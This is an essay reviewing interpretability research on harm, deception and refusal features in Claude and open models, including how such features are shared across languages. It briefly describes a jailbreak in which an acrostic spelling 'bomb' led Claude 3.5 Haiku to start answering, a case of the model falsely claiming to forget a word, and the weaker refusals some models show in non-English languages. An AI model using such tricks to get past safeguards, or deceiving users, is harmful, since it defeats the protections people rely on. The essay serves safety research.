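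Setting a feature for hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum activation made the model alternate between racist abuse and attacks on itself for having written it. The researchers found this unnerving and thought it suggested an internal conflict of sorts. Mowshowitz hadn't predicted the result but thought it made sense given how Anthropic had trained the model. The steering continued throughout, so the feature might contribute to both the abuse and the condemnation. Alternatively, the model might have read back its own words and condemned them as it would abuse from anyone else. Weakening the feature while the model reads a hateful passage would help to separate these explanations. If the model still condemned the passage, the condemnation would not depend on this feature.

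The best evidence of a link between a harm feature and a verdict comes from a general harm feature, which is active on texts about drugs, credit card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. The researchers gave the model a request for instructions for making methamphetamine, followed by the first word of an answer, "I". They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the next word being "cannot". Their measure, called attribution, is

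$$a_i = f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot \nabla_x\left(\ell_{\text{cannot}} - \ell_{\text{baseline}}\right).$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's score for a possible next token, and the baseline is either another token's score or the average score over all tokens. The gradient $\nabla_x$ is the rate at which the difference between these two scores changes with the residual-stream vector. For example, if a feature has a strength of 4 and each unit raises the difference by 0.5, its attribution is 2. The general harm feature had the highest attribution.

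Attribution only approximates a feature's effect, because the effect may not grow linearly with the feature's strength. On two other prompts, the researchers compared attribution with the actual effect of setting each feature to zero and found a correlation of about 0.8. The estimate for the refusal is therefore credible, and it has an advantage over the steering tests because it applies to the feature at its normal strength.

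This result still comes from a single request. The subjects vary enough that the feature probably doesn't track one topic, such as drugs, but it might track sensitive subjects as a group. A nurse might ask how to recognise a methamphetamine overdose, or a customer might ask how to report a stolen credit card. Both questions involve subjects on the list, but neither should be refused. A feature for harmful requests should be much less active on these questions. If it were as active on them as on harmful requests, something else would have to determine whether the model refuses.

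### The word the model claimed to forget

In one case, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word, and it falsely claimed to have done so. A transformer cannot forget a word on request, because the word remains in the conversation and the model can still use it when processing later tokens.

The researchers found that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. The passages that activate it most strongly include one about a character in a terrible quandary, and the nearest features in the dictionary concern trade-offs, opposing principles, reluctance and guilt. When the researchers set the conflict feature to twice its observed maximum immediately before the answer, the model's response included the word and an explanation that it could not actually forget information. Strengthening a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate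 answer.

The result is useful because the researchers might never have thought to look for internal conflict. But the feature could be responding to the dilemma the request created rather than to lying, since the model had to either pretend to comply or admit that it couldn't. To test this, researchers could ask the model to do two incompatible things and make sure that it answers honestly. If the feature were just as active, its activity before the false answer would be evidence about the request rather than the lie.

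The two successful edits, one to a feature for dilemmas and one to a feature for honesty, led to the same correction, which also makes it harder to trust either label. Perhaps both features make the model pay more attention to the conflict between what it is asked to do and what it can do, or perhaps many other edits would also have disrupted the false claim. Strengthening an unrelated feature by a similar amount would help to rule out the second possibility.

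There is some doubt that the original answer was deceptive. Mowshowitz at first found it odd to call it deceptive, because he thought Claude was right to go along with a request to forget something. Another commentator persuaded him that the answer was plainly dishonest, though only in the sense of playing along with a social fiction. A stronger example would be the model misleading someone who relies on its answer, such as a user who asks whether a private address is still available in the conversation.

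### The argument for optimism, and the cautions

Templeton and colleagues see two reasons to hope that features could help with safety. The features remain meaningful on the model's activity on images, which is very different from anything in the SAEs' training data. Features also often respond to both abstract discussions and concrete instances of the same thing, as the unsafe code feature does with security vulnerabilities. If this holds widely, an SAE trained on texts that discuss a danger could help researchers notice the danger itself when it occurs, even in a form absent from the training data. They describe this hope as a "test set for safety", a way to check whether a model that behaves well in training will also behave well in use.

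The observation about images is stronger, because it shows that the SAEs can work outside the kind of data they learned from. The observation about abstract and concrete examples is ambiguous, because the topic account also predicts that a feature would be active on both an essay about vulnerabilities and a vulnerable program. This would cause false alarms in a monitoring system, since a student's question about how backdoors work could activate the same feature as an attempt to install one. Mowshowitz likewise doubted that sharing between the abstract and the concrete was obviously good news, although he found the image result encouraging. It would help to show that a feature responds to essays about vulnerabilities and to vulnerable programs but not to secure programs. Only the search for the unsafe code feature included anything like a test on secure programs.

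The researchers are cautious about what the features mean, and their introduction distinguishes between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. A person who reads *Othello* needs to know about lies to follow the plot. The steering test with the secrecy feature concerns capability, because it shows what the model can do when someone changes the feature's activity. Only in the forgetting case did the model make a false statement without any such change. A label such as "deception" might suggest that each of the three requires the others, but a feature with that label could be active while the model truthfully summarises a fraud trial.

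*Scaling Monosemanticity* also describes these features as unsurprising, since the training data contains many stories of people betraying each other. Mowshowitz argues that such features have to exist, because a model that didn't represent deception would constantly mispredict human writing. On this view, finding a betrayal feature is almost no evidence about how the model itself behaves.

One of the paper's smaller experiments shows the danger of reading too much into a feature's label. The researchers asked the model questions about itself, such as how it was doing and what was going on in its head, and removed the features that were also active on a question about the weather. Among the top remaining features was one for saying "I'm fine" or giving some other positive but insincere answer. This feature may have responded to the situation and not to any insincerity, since one of the questions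 was "How are you doing?", to which "I'm fine" is the standard reply. Its activation therefore doesn't show that the model was hiding its feelings. Other top features concerned AI as a threat to humanity, and the researchers suggest that the model might use such a feature when explaining that it is trained to be harmless.

The more interesting question, according to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, is when these features are active, for example during attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Answering it has been laborious. Anthropic reported in 2026 that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and that many of the features concern syntax or particular words. The company used contrastive prompts to isolate groups of relevant features in its later model Claude Opus 4.6, but still found studying transcripts this way unwieldy.

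## Claude 3.5 Haiku and open models: how many features languages share

Finding Claude 3 Sonnet's betrayal feature active in Korean would suggest that the model treats betrayal in an unusual way if few of its other features were active in both English and Korean. If many were, the result would be unremarkable and would give little evidence about whether the feature tracks betrayal or family quarrels.

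Researchers have since studied how languages share features, using ordinary material such as opposites, plurals and slang. They found many shared features in the middle layers of several models, along with features that respond mainly to one language.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese. The missing word was the opposite of "small", and each version ended with an opening quotation mark so that the model's next word would be its answer.

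This study used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, with 30 million features across all layers. An SAE rebuilds a vector from one point in the model, while a transcoder learns to reproduce what some of the model's layers compute. It replaces the neurons in the layers that process each token separately, but not the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Because its features stand in for the model's computation, the researchers could estimate how much each one contributed to other features and to the answer. They drew these contributions as a network called an attribution graph, removed the weaker parts and grouped related features by hand.

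The graphs for the three prompts were very similar. In each, the answer depended on a word, the operation to perform on it and the language of the prompt. The researchers tested each of these by suppressing the relevant features and activating features from a different prompt in their place.

| Part of the task | Where its features are active | Replacement | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word ("small") | Early layers, on the word for "small" | Heat features from an English prompt about "hot" | The opposite of "hot", in the prompt's language |
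| Operation (opposite) | Middle layers, on the last token | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small", in the prompt's language |
| Language | First few layers, on the last token | Features for a different language | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

The heat and synonym features came from English prompts, yet they led to French answers in the French sentence and Chinese answers in the Chinese one. This is better evidence that the languages share features than activation alone. If the model had a separate mechanism for synonyms in each language, there would be no reason to expect features from English prompts to work in the other two. The synonym edit had to be unnaturally strong, at about four times the features' normal activity, before the answer changed, though this threshold was similar in all three languages.

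The three prompts share more active features than influential ones. Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers considered multilingual, 20 (74%) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after the weaker parts were removed. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) describes a similar gap in spatial reasoning tasks, where languages share some features when measured by how often they activate, but substantially fewer when measured by their effect on the model's predictions. A harm feature that is active in Korean could therefore have less influence there than in English.

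These 27 features are not a random sample of the dictionary, because Lindsey and colleagues chose to publish cases where their method succeeded. They estimate that it gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even in this case, the graph leaves out an important step. The features for "opposite" appear to influence the answer partly by changing which tokens the attention layers draw on, which the method cannot trace.

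A replication with a different method makes it less likely that the result depends on the transcoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats the task in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, using the model's own neurons instead of a learned dictionary. It reports tens of neurons that strongly encode the word's meaning regardless of language, and hundreds that encode the language.

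### Sharing across whole paragraphs

For a broader estimate, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. At each layer, they recorded every feature that was active anywhere in a paragraph, then compared the sets for two languages. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets, their overlap is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If an English paragraph activates 300 features, its Chinese translation activates 300, and 100 features are common to both, the overlap is $100 / 500 = 0.2$. The researchers also calculated the overlap between unrelated paragraphs, because some features are active on almost any text.

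Translations shared the most features in the middle layers, while features near the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to a language. A smaller model showed less sharing than Claude 3.5 Haiku, especially between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. The paper presents these results as curves and doesn't give a single percentage for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

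The comparison with unrelated paragraphs removes features for text in general, but not features for specific names and dates, which would add to the overlap between, say, a paragraph about Napoleon and its French translation. Shared names are less of a problem for English and Chinese, which use different scripts, so the improvement for those pairs is stronger evidence of shared concepts.

Anthropic's public summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, describes the shared features as "indicating a degree of conceptual universality". The universality is partial because the model still favours English in some ways. The shared features for "large" often have a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its equivalents in other languages. Answers in those languages depend more on additional features that promote a specific word in one language. Lindsey and colleagues conclude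 that the model's representation is multilingual, with English as its default output.

### Grammar in 23 languages

Grammar is a useful comparison because linguists have already labelled it in detail. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied categories such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages. They used two open models of about the same size: Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for all 23 languages.

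The researchers trained an SAE on the residual stream at layer 16, in the middle of each model. For each category and language, they trained a classifier to recognise the category from the same layer's activity. They estimated how much each SAE feature affected the classifier's decision and kept the 32 most influential features for each language.

The overlap between languages was as high as 50%. For two sets of 32, this means about 21 features in common, since $21 / (64 - 21) \approx 0.49$. Chance cannot explain this. The dictionary has roughly 33,000 features, so two random sets of 32 would have an average of

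$$\frac{32 \times 32}{33{,}000} \approx 0.03$$

features in common. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 of the languages that mark grammatical gender.

Grammatical gender is a demanding case because words for the same thing can have different genders in different languages. The word for "bridge" is feminine in German and masculine in French, so a feature that helps to identify gender in both languages has to follow each language's grammar and not only the word's meaning.

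When the researchers removed the influence of every feature that was important in at least two languages, the classifiers' average performance on Llama-3-8B fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Some decline was inevitable because they had selected these features for their effect on the classifiers. A more informative result is that removing only the most multilingual quarter of the features caused almost all of the decline, lowering performance to 64%.

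The researchers then tested whether the features affect what the model writes. They had the model translate between English, French, German and Turkish while setting a single feature to a multiple of its highest observed activation. Setting a plural feature, for example, might turn a singular verb into a plural one. In each condition, they counted how many of 64 translations changed in the intended way. Changing one feature was often enough to produce the intended change, though for some categories it often wasn't, and it rarely affected other grammatical categories. On more natural sentences, the edits sometimes failed or produced broken text. The researchers also had to adjust the strength for different languages, so a feature that two languages share may not work equally well in both.

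Even with grammar, it can be hard to distinguish a concept from others that often occur with it. Pairs of grammatical values shared an average of 13.9% of their multilingual features, but masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6%. Words often express both, as the French pronoun "il" does, so a feature that is active on "il" could be tracking gender, number or the combination. Researchers can separate them by testing "elle", which changes only the gender, and "ils", which changes only the number.

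The SAE's training text may also affect how much sharing between languages it reveals. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their SAEs on mostly English text, so a concept that appears only in Chinese might not get its own feature. They checked how well the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original vector. On a scale where 1 means no loss and 0 means as bad as deleting the vector, the Llama SAE scored about 0.93 in English and French, 0.85 in Turkish and 0.81 in Chinese. The SAE therefore describes Chinese reasonably well, but less completely than English.

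The amount of overlap between languages was largely the same in both models, even though Aya's training was more balanced. This suggests that languages don't share features only because the model internally translates everything into English, although English can still be a model's default. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tests this more directly by training models on different proportions of English, and reports shared circuits even when no language dominated the training text.

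### Features that respond mainly to one language

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) looked for features that languages don't share. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, they examined 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers. They used one existing SAE per layer, with about two million features in total. These SAEs describe what each layer's feed-forward part adds to the residual stream, not the residual stream itself.

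For each feature $j$ and language $k$, they measured the fraction $p_j^k$ of tokens on which the feature was active. They then divided each fraction by the total over all languages to get $q_j^k$, and calculated the entropy:

$$H_j = -\sum_k q_j^k \ln q_j^k.$$

A low entropy means the feature is active mostly in one language. With three languages, for example, a feature might be active on 40% of French tokens and 5% of tokens in each of the other two. Dividing each rate by their sum gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, for an entropy of about 0.64. If the feature were equally active in all three, its entropy would be $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

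Andrylie and colleagues found 540 features that were specific to one language and 503 that two or more languages shared. They counted only features that were active on more than 10% of the tokens and at least 98% of the examples in some language. This test finds features for general patterns in a language, such as common endings and function words, but excludes nearly all features for particular subjects, including any for the Golden Gate Bridge or betrayal. The counts therefore don't show that about half of all features are language-specific.

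Two Korean-specific features are active on at least 98% of the Korean examples, but their published descriptions mention King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. Few of those sentences would be about the fifteenth-century king, so the features can't respond only to him. The researchers warn that basing descriptions on the examples that activate a feature most strongly can bias them. A harm label on a feature that is active this often would be suspect for the same reason.

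The features do follow language closely in other tests. Weakening a language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had comparatively little effect on other languages. Strengthening them could change the language of the output. In one example with German features, the model wrote a line of Python with the commands still in English and the quoted text in German, so it apparently could still follow the conventions of code.

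Andrylie and colleagues also used the features to identify the language of a text. They counted how often each language's features were active and chose the language with the highest count. On a standard test set, this was only slightly less accurate than fastText, a widely used language identifier. The method can favour languages that have more features, especially when a text mixes languages. Its accuracy shows that an SAE can contain many features that reliably indicate a particular language, even though the same model has features that work in all 15.

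Weakening the features shared by all 15 languages, by contrast, made predictions worse in every language. The researchers describe the effect as even, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by about 10% in English and 26% in Turkish in the strongest test. The same features can evidently be more important in some languages than in others, at least when researchers disturb them by a fixed amount.

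### Why both results can be true

In Llama 3.2 1B, language-specific features and features shared by two to eight languages were mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers.

This only partly agrees with the results for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the earliest layers were also highly language-specific. The difference may come from what each study counted. Andrylie and colleagues counted only very frequent features, which could include features for commas and other punctuation that many languages share. Lindsey and colleagues counted every active feature, including those for individual words, and most words differ between English, French and Chinese. In both studies, late layers are more language-specific than middle ones, which makes sense because the model has to produce a word in some language.

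Qian and Scherrer studied the order in which this happens by copying vectors between prompts. They chose sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the residual-stream vector at the last token of the successful prompt into the same position in the unsuccessful one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied a vector from a different sentence. If both vectors had the same effect, the effect could not depend on the sentence's content.

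In the 34-layer Gemma model, copying a vector from a successful translation into English began to switch the output to English at layers 15 and 16, whichever sentence the vector came from. At layer 17, a vector from the matching sentence became more useful than the control, a vector from a different sentence. On multiple-choice questions about a passage, accuracy with the matching vector likewise rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while the control reached only 26%, about chance. The choice between closely related languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, came in later layers.

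| Model | Default to English | Content | Choice between related languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (34 layers) | Layer 16 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (32 layers) | Layer 18 | Layer 19 | Layer 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 24 |

All three models followed the same order, although the changes in Llama were more gradual. The layer numbers show when information at the last token can change the output, but the model may have computed that information earlier, at other tokens. The results are therefore compatible with Claude 3.5 Haiku having features in its first few layers that recognise the language of the prompt, which is a separate step from determining the language of the next word.

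The same study shows that SAE features can miss a signal that affects the output. In Gemma, copying or adding ordinary vectors switched 76–97% of outputs to English. After edits to the SAE features that seemed most relevant, only 0–5% of outputs were in English, the same as with no edit. Reconstruction was very accurate in this model, so poor reconstruction alone doesn't explain the failure, but the dictionary or the choice of features may. For related languages, a few features described the difference well, but editing them at the last token didn't change the output language. A judgment about wrongdoing could likewise affect a model's answer without having its own feature, and a clearly labelled feature could have no effect at the position where researchers edit it.

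The layer an SAE is trained on therefore strongly affects tests of whether a feature is multilingual. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, and Brinkmann and colleagues also used a middle layer, where later work suggests that languages share many features. An SAE trained on a late layer would probably contain more features for producing specific words in specific languages. If a harm feature from that SAE were inactive in Korean, the model might still have a shared representation of that harm several layers earlier.

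### What a shared feature may respond to

Some widely shared features have almost nothing to do with meaning. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines features that are active in at least four of six languages just before a model answers a reasoning problem. The most consistent ones responded to full stops and colons, to words that introduce an answer, such as "is" and the German "ist", and to the beginnings of steps. Measuring just before the answer favours such features, but they still meet a common definition of sharing. *LangFIR* (2026) describes two even less informative features in Llama 3.1 8B, one active on 88% of tokens and the other responding to headings and punctuation.

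Other shared features respond to a text's style. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) compares slang with literal language, which serves as the near-miss case, in English and two other languages. It lists features that are more active on slang in all three. One feature was active on 45.9% of the English slang and 2.1% of the literal English, a difference of about 44 percentage points. The average difference across the three languages was 19.9 points, so the other two averaged only about 8. The feature is shared, but it distinguishes slang from literal language far better in English, and a harm feature could be uneven in the same way.

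Since languages share features for opposites, plurals, slang and full stops, sharing has no particular connection with morality. It also does little to decide between the topic account and the concept account. Bayes' rule shows how much a shared feature should change someone's mind:

$$\frac{P(\text{concept} \mid \text{shared})}{P(\text{topic} \mid \text{shared})} = \frac{P(\text{shared} \mid \text{concept})}{P(\text{shared} \mid \text{topic})} \times \frac{P(\text{concept})}{P(\text{topic})}.$$

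Suppose, with invented figures, that a middle-layer feature is equally likely to track a kind of wrongdoing or only a topic. If it has a 70% chance of being shared across languages in the first case and a 60% chance in the second, then learning that it is shared raises the probability that it tracks wrongdoing from 50% to only 54%. A feature that tracks wrongdoing might also have a 90% chance of being inactive on an innocent case about the same topic, compared with 10% for a feature that tracks the topic. Finding the feature inactive on that case would by itself raise the probability from 50% to 90%.

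Sharing across languages is still evidence against some explanations of a feature, such as that it responds to English spelling. Successful swaps like those in the antonym task show that a feature can have the same function in several languages. But that function may be to represent a subject, a grammatical category or a style.

### From particular harms to a refusal

Claude 3.5 Haiku also has features for harmful requests, and Lindsey and colleagues traced how these features lead to a refusal. In one example, the model refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia because mixing them produces a toxic gas. It will write one for either product alone, so a feature for cleaning products would not be enough to explain the refusal.

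To look beyond individual prompts, the researchers started from a general feature for harmful requests and used the transcoder's overall connections to find the features that contribute to it. Many of these respond to particular kinds of harm, such as backdoors in computer hacking, and are active mostly on ordinary text like that in the model's initial training. They feed into features that respond to many kinds of harmful request, typically when a user makes one in a conversation with the model, and those features in turn promote features for refusing. The researchers also examined 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals. These formed loose groups, which suggests a mechanism more complicated than a single switch between harmful and harmless.

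Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about many separate kinds of harm during its initial training, and that later training as an assistant connects them to general features for harmful requests. They base this partly on the finding that dictionaries trained only on initial training data contained very few refusal features. If they are right, a model could have a detailed representation of some harm before it learns to refuse anything.

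Representing a dangerous subject is not enough to make the model refuse, as one attempt to trick it shows. The user spelled "bomb" with the first letters of four words and asked the model to put the letters together and explain how to make one. The model wrote "BOMB" and began to answer before it stopped itself. On the word "BOMB", the two most relevant features for harmful requests or refusals reached only about 30% and 10% of their highest activity on a direct request. The model had written the weapon's name but apparently hadn't connected it with the request for instructions.

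The researchers then edited features at that word. Strengthening a feature for making a bomb activated the features for harmful requests and could make the model refuse immediately. Strengthening features that respond to the word "bomb" in more general contexts never made a refusal the most likely outcome, and raised its probability to 6% at most. This is evidence that the model distinguishes the topic of bombs from a request to make one. But the evidence comes from one prompt, and the successful edit set the feature to ten times its activity later in the same response. The experiment also measured refusals, and the requests a model refuses may not match the actions it represents as wrong.

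Lindsey and colleagues don't describe any test of the refusal circuit outside English or state the language of the 200 prompts. The antonym results make it plausible that the features for particular harms are active in several languages, but the connections from those features to a refusal could still be weaker in some of them, for example if the assistant training contained far more English than Korean. A good test would be to translate the bleach and ammonia prompt, along with the two harmless requests for a single product, and check in each language whether the general harm feature is active only on the dangerous combination.

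## Harm features in three open models and eight languages

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) compared harm features across eight languages in three open models. For each language, they identified the features that best predict harmful answers, then counted how many each pair of languages shared.

The number of top harm features that languages share depends heavily on the model. In the late layers of Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic and Russian share roughly three of their top five. In the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, every pair of languages shares fewer than one on average. Both results are hard to interpret, because the features predict how the model will answer and the study doesn't include a set of innocent questions.

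### How the study chose its harm features

Upadhyaya and Sikdar used the assistant-trained versions of three models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers), Meta's Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and Google's Gemma-2-9B (42 layers). Each model had a separate SAE for the residual stream after every layer. They trained the SAEs for Qwen and Llama themselves and used Google's published ones for Gemma.

The questions came from TechHazardQA, a set of 7,745 potentially harmful or unethical questions about technology. Many are indirect. One of the study's examples asks how to disguise the contents of packages during transport, which either a smuggler or someone sending jewellery might want to know. The researchers translated the English questions into Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi with Google Translate.

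Each model answered the questions, and three other language models voted on whether each answer was harmful. In a sample of 200 answers per language, the majority vote matched human labels about 94% of the time. Refusals, incoherent answers and repetitive answers counted as harmless.

The researchers recorded the features at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer began. They then calculated the mutual information between each feature and the harmfulness of the answer, which measures how much the feature helps to predict the label:

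$$I(F; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid F).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be harmful, and $H(Y \mid F)$ is the average uncertainty left for someone who knows the feature's activity.

In an invented example, a model gets 50 questions about shipping and 50 about weapons. It gives harmful answers to 30 of the shipping questions but only 5 of the weapons questions, because it usually refuses those. Overall, 35% of its answers are harmful, so the uncertainty about whether an answer is harmful is 0.93 bits. If a feature is active on exactly the shipping questions, knowing whether it is active reduces that uncertainty to an average of 0.72 bits. The mutual information between the feature and harmfulness is the difference, 0.21 bits.

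Mutual information doesn't show whether a feature predicts harmful or harmless answers, so the researchers called a feature a harm feature if its average strength was higher before harmful answers, and a harmless feature if it was higher before harmless ones. For each language and layer, they kept the five highest-scoring features of each kind. In the invented example, the feature for shipping would be a harm feature.

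### Two measures of overlap

To compare two languages, the researchers used Jaccard overlap, the ratio of shared to total features that Lindsey and colleagues had applied to whole paragraphs. If two lists of five have three features in common, there are seven different features altogether, so the overlap is

$$J = \frac{3}{5 + 5 - 3} = \frac{3}{7} \approx 0.43.$$

One shared feature gives an overlap score of 0.11, two give 0.25 and four give 0.67. Random lists would almost never share a feature, because even the smallest dictionaries in the study, Gemma's, have 16,384 features per layer.

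Jaccard overlap ignores features that are similar but not identical. If an SAE has one feature for Arabic requests about hacking and another for the same requests in Russian, the two lists could have no features in common even though the features point in nearly the same direction. The researchers therefore also calculated decoder cosine. For each feature in list $A$, this measure finds the feature in list $B$ with the most similar direction, and then averages the similarities:

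$$\mathrm{DecCos}(A, B) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{i \in A} \max_{j \in B} \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert \, \lVert d_j \rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the example, each of the three shared features has a similarity of 1. If the best matches for the other two have similarities of 0.3 and 0.1, the decoder cosine is $(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.3 + 0.1)/5 = 0.68$. Two lists with no features in common could still score 0.4 if their directions were moderately similar.

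At layer 25 of Llama, the English and Hindi harm features have no overlap and a decoder cosine of 0.021. Random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have an average cosine of about 0.02, so by either measure the English and Hindi features are about as different as random features.

### From early layers to late ones

Upadhyaya and Sikdar divided each model's layers into early, middle and late thirds and averaged the overlap within each third. In the early layers, no pair of languages had an overlap above 0.096. The features there had almost no mutual information with the answers, so the top five were probably close to an arbitrary selection, and the low overlap doesn't show that the languages represent harm differently.

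The languages shared more features in the middle layers, where other studies also found many shared features for ordinary concepts and grammar. In Gemma, German and Russian had an overlap of 0.314 for harm features, and German and Chinese had an overlap of 0.429 for harmless features. But the features that best predicted the answers were mostly in the late layers, including for all eight languages in Qwen and Gemma.

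| Model | Highest reported late overlap for harm features | Highest late overlap with English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.515 (Arabic and Russian) | 0.125 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.299 (Indonesian and Chinese) | 0.042 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.081 | 0.033 |

Two languages would average 0.081, Llama's maximum, if they shared one feature at about seven of the ten late layers and none at the others. Qwen's overlap for Arabic and Russian is far higher at 0.515, and its decoder cosine for the pair is 0.684. Shared spelling can't explain this overlap, because the two languages use different scripts and belong to different families.

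English shared the least with other languages in the late layers of all three models. This is surprising because English dominates the training of many models, and researchers often treat it as the source from which safety training spreads to other languages. The models may have a separate mechanism for English, or the difference may come from the labels. On a second set of prompts, for example, Llama gave harmful answers to 12.22% of the English versions and 28.52% of the Chinese ones. If a model refuses a question in English and answers it in Chinese, the same question counts as harmless in one list and harmful in the other. The top features could then differ even if the model represented the question the same way in both languages. To check this, researchers could use the labels from the English answers to select features in every language.

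Comparing only the top five features also limits what the overlap can show. If two languages had the same ten useful features, but the top five in one were the bottom five in the other, the Jaccard overlap would be zero. With lists this short, changing one feature can also reduce the overlap from 0.43 to 0.25. Upadhyaya and Sikdar acknowledge that the top five are a coarse approximation and that other list lengths might give different results.

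The SAEs also differ between models, which complicates the comparison. They have 114,688 features per layer for Qwen, 32,768 for Llama and 16,384 for Gemma, and Gemma's were trained on the model before it was trained as an assistant. The difference between Qwen and Llama may therefore partly reflect their SAEs. Training several SAEs of different sizes on the same model would show how much the SAE affects the results.

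### Harm features that also affect the language

A feature that predicts harmful Hindi answers may have a similar direction to a feature for Hindi itself. Upadhyaya and Sikdar call this entanglement. To measure it, they again used mutual information to select the five features that best distinguish prompts in one language from those in the other seven. They then compared these language features with the same language's harm features.

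In the late layers, the decoder cosine between the two lists averaged 0.34 in Qwen and 0.30 in Llama, but only 0.08 to 0.13 in Gemma. The highest value was 0.57, for Hindi in Qwen. In that case, few features were in both lists (Jaccard overlap 0.09), so most of the similarity came from different features with related directions.

Entanglement makes it hard to edit a model's harm features without also affecting its language features. If a harm direction and a language direction have a cosine of 0.5, subtracting 4 units along the harm direction also subtracts 2 units along the language direction. The researchers tested this by setting the top five Hindi harm features to zero while each model generated the first 100 tokens of its answers.

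| Model | Decoder cosine with Hindi features | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Fully fluent answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.518 | 27.16% | 8.21% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.541 | 50.93% | 19.64% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.041 | 10.86% | 7.54% | 95.4% |

Harmful answers became less common in all three models. Gemma still answered in Hindi, but a substantial share of Llama's and Qwen's text was no longer in Hindi. The side effects were generally larger in models with greater entanglement, though Llama, despite its lower decoder cosine, gave slightly less fluent answers than Qwen.

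The side effects make the reduction in harmful answers less impressive. The judges had instructions to count incoherent or repetitive text as safe, so an edit that damaged the model's Hindi could lower the harmful rate without making the model more cautious. A switch to another language could also lower the rate if the model refuses more readily in that language. Judging only fluent answers in Hindi would help separate these effects.

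An experiment with Vietnamese and Chinese shows that even shared features may not be neutral between languages. At layer 19 of Qwen, the two languages' features had an overlap of 0.428. When the researchers suppressed the Vietnamese harmless features and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with the Chinese ones, the proportion of lines in Vietnamese fell by about 61 percentage points. When they repeated the experiment with features chosen to be nearly perpendicular to the language features, the proportion fell by only about 1 point, but harmful answers declined less, by 2.43 points instead of 4.00.

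There is better evidence that the harm features aren't specific to TechHazardQA. Upadhyaya and Sikdar suppressed the features they had found in Llama while the model answered prompts from MultiJail, another multilingual safety test. In English, the share of harmful answers fell from 12.22% to 5.12%, and 92.6% of answers were fully fluent, so damaged text is unlikely to account for the whole drop. The features seem to influence harmful answers, but this result doesn't show what they respond to. The researchers don't describe the texts that activate individual features, and they withhold the features' numbers to prevent misuse.

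### Predicting an answer and recognising wrongdoing

A feature that predicts harmful answers may not detect harm. Assistant models learn to refuse requests that they detect as harmful, and the study counts refusals as harmless. The study would therefore classify a feature for wrongdoing as harmless if the model refused whenever that feature was active. The harm features might instead be active when a dangerous question looks innocent, because the model is more likely to answer such questions.

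Judges usually count incoherent answers as harmless, and a model that often writes broken Hindi will produce many such answers. A feature that predicts fluent Hindi could then qualify as a harm feature, because the answers judged harmful would mostly be fluent.

The position where the researchers recorded the features also makes refusal a likely influence. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the residual stream at two positions in two earlier Llama models and an earlier Qwen model. The first was the last token of the user's instruction, and the second was the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the chat format's own tokens. To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, they used harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless requests that the models refused.

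At the last token of the instruction, the harmful requests that the models accepted were mostly closer to other harmful requests. At the last token of the prompt, they were closer to accepted harmless requests. The harmless requests that the models refused showed the opposite pattern. The vectors therefore grouped mainly by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by the model's decision at the end of the full prompt, which is where Upadhyaya and Sikdar recorded their features.

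A separate problem is that translation preserves both a question's topic and its suspiciousness. A question about hiding packages is still about packages in Arabic, and just as suspicious, so a feature for shipping would be active in both languages, as would a feature for smuggling. An overlap of 0.515 is therefore compatible with both the topic account and the concept account, and the study has no innocent questions on the same subjects that could distinguish them.

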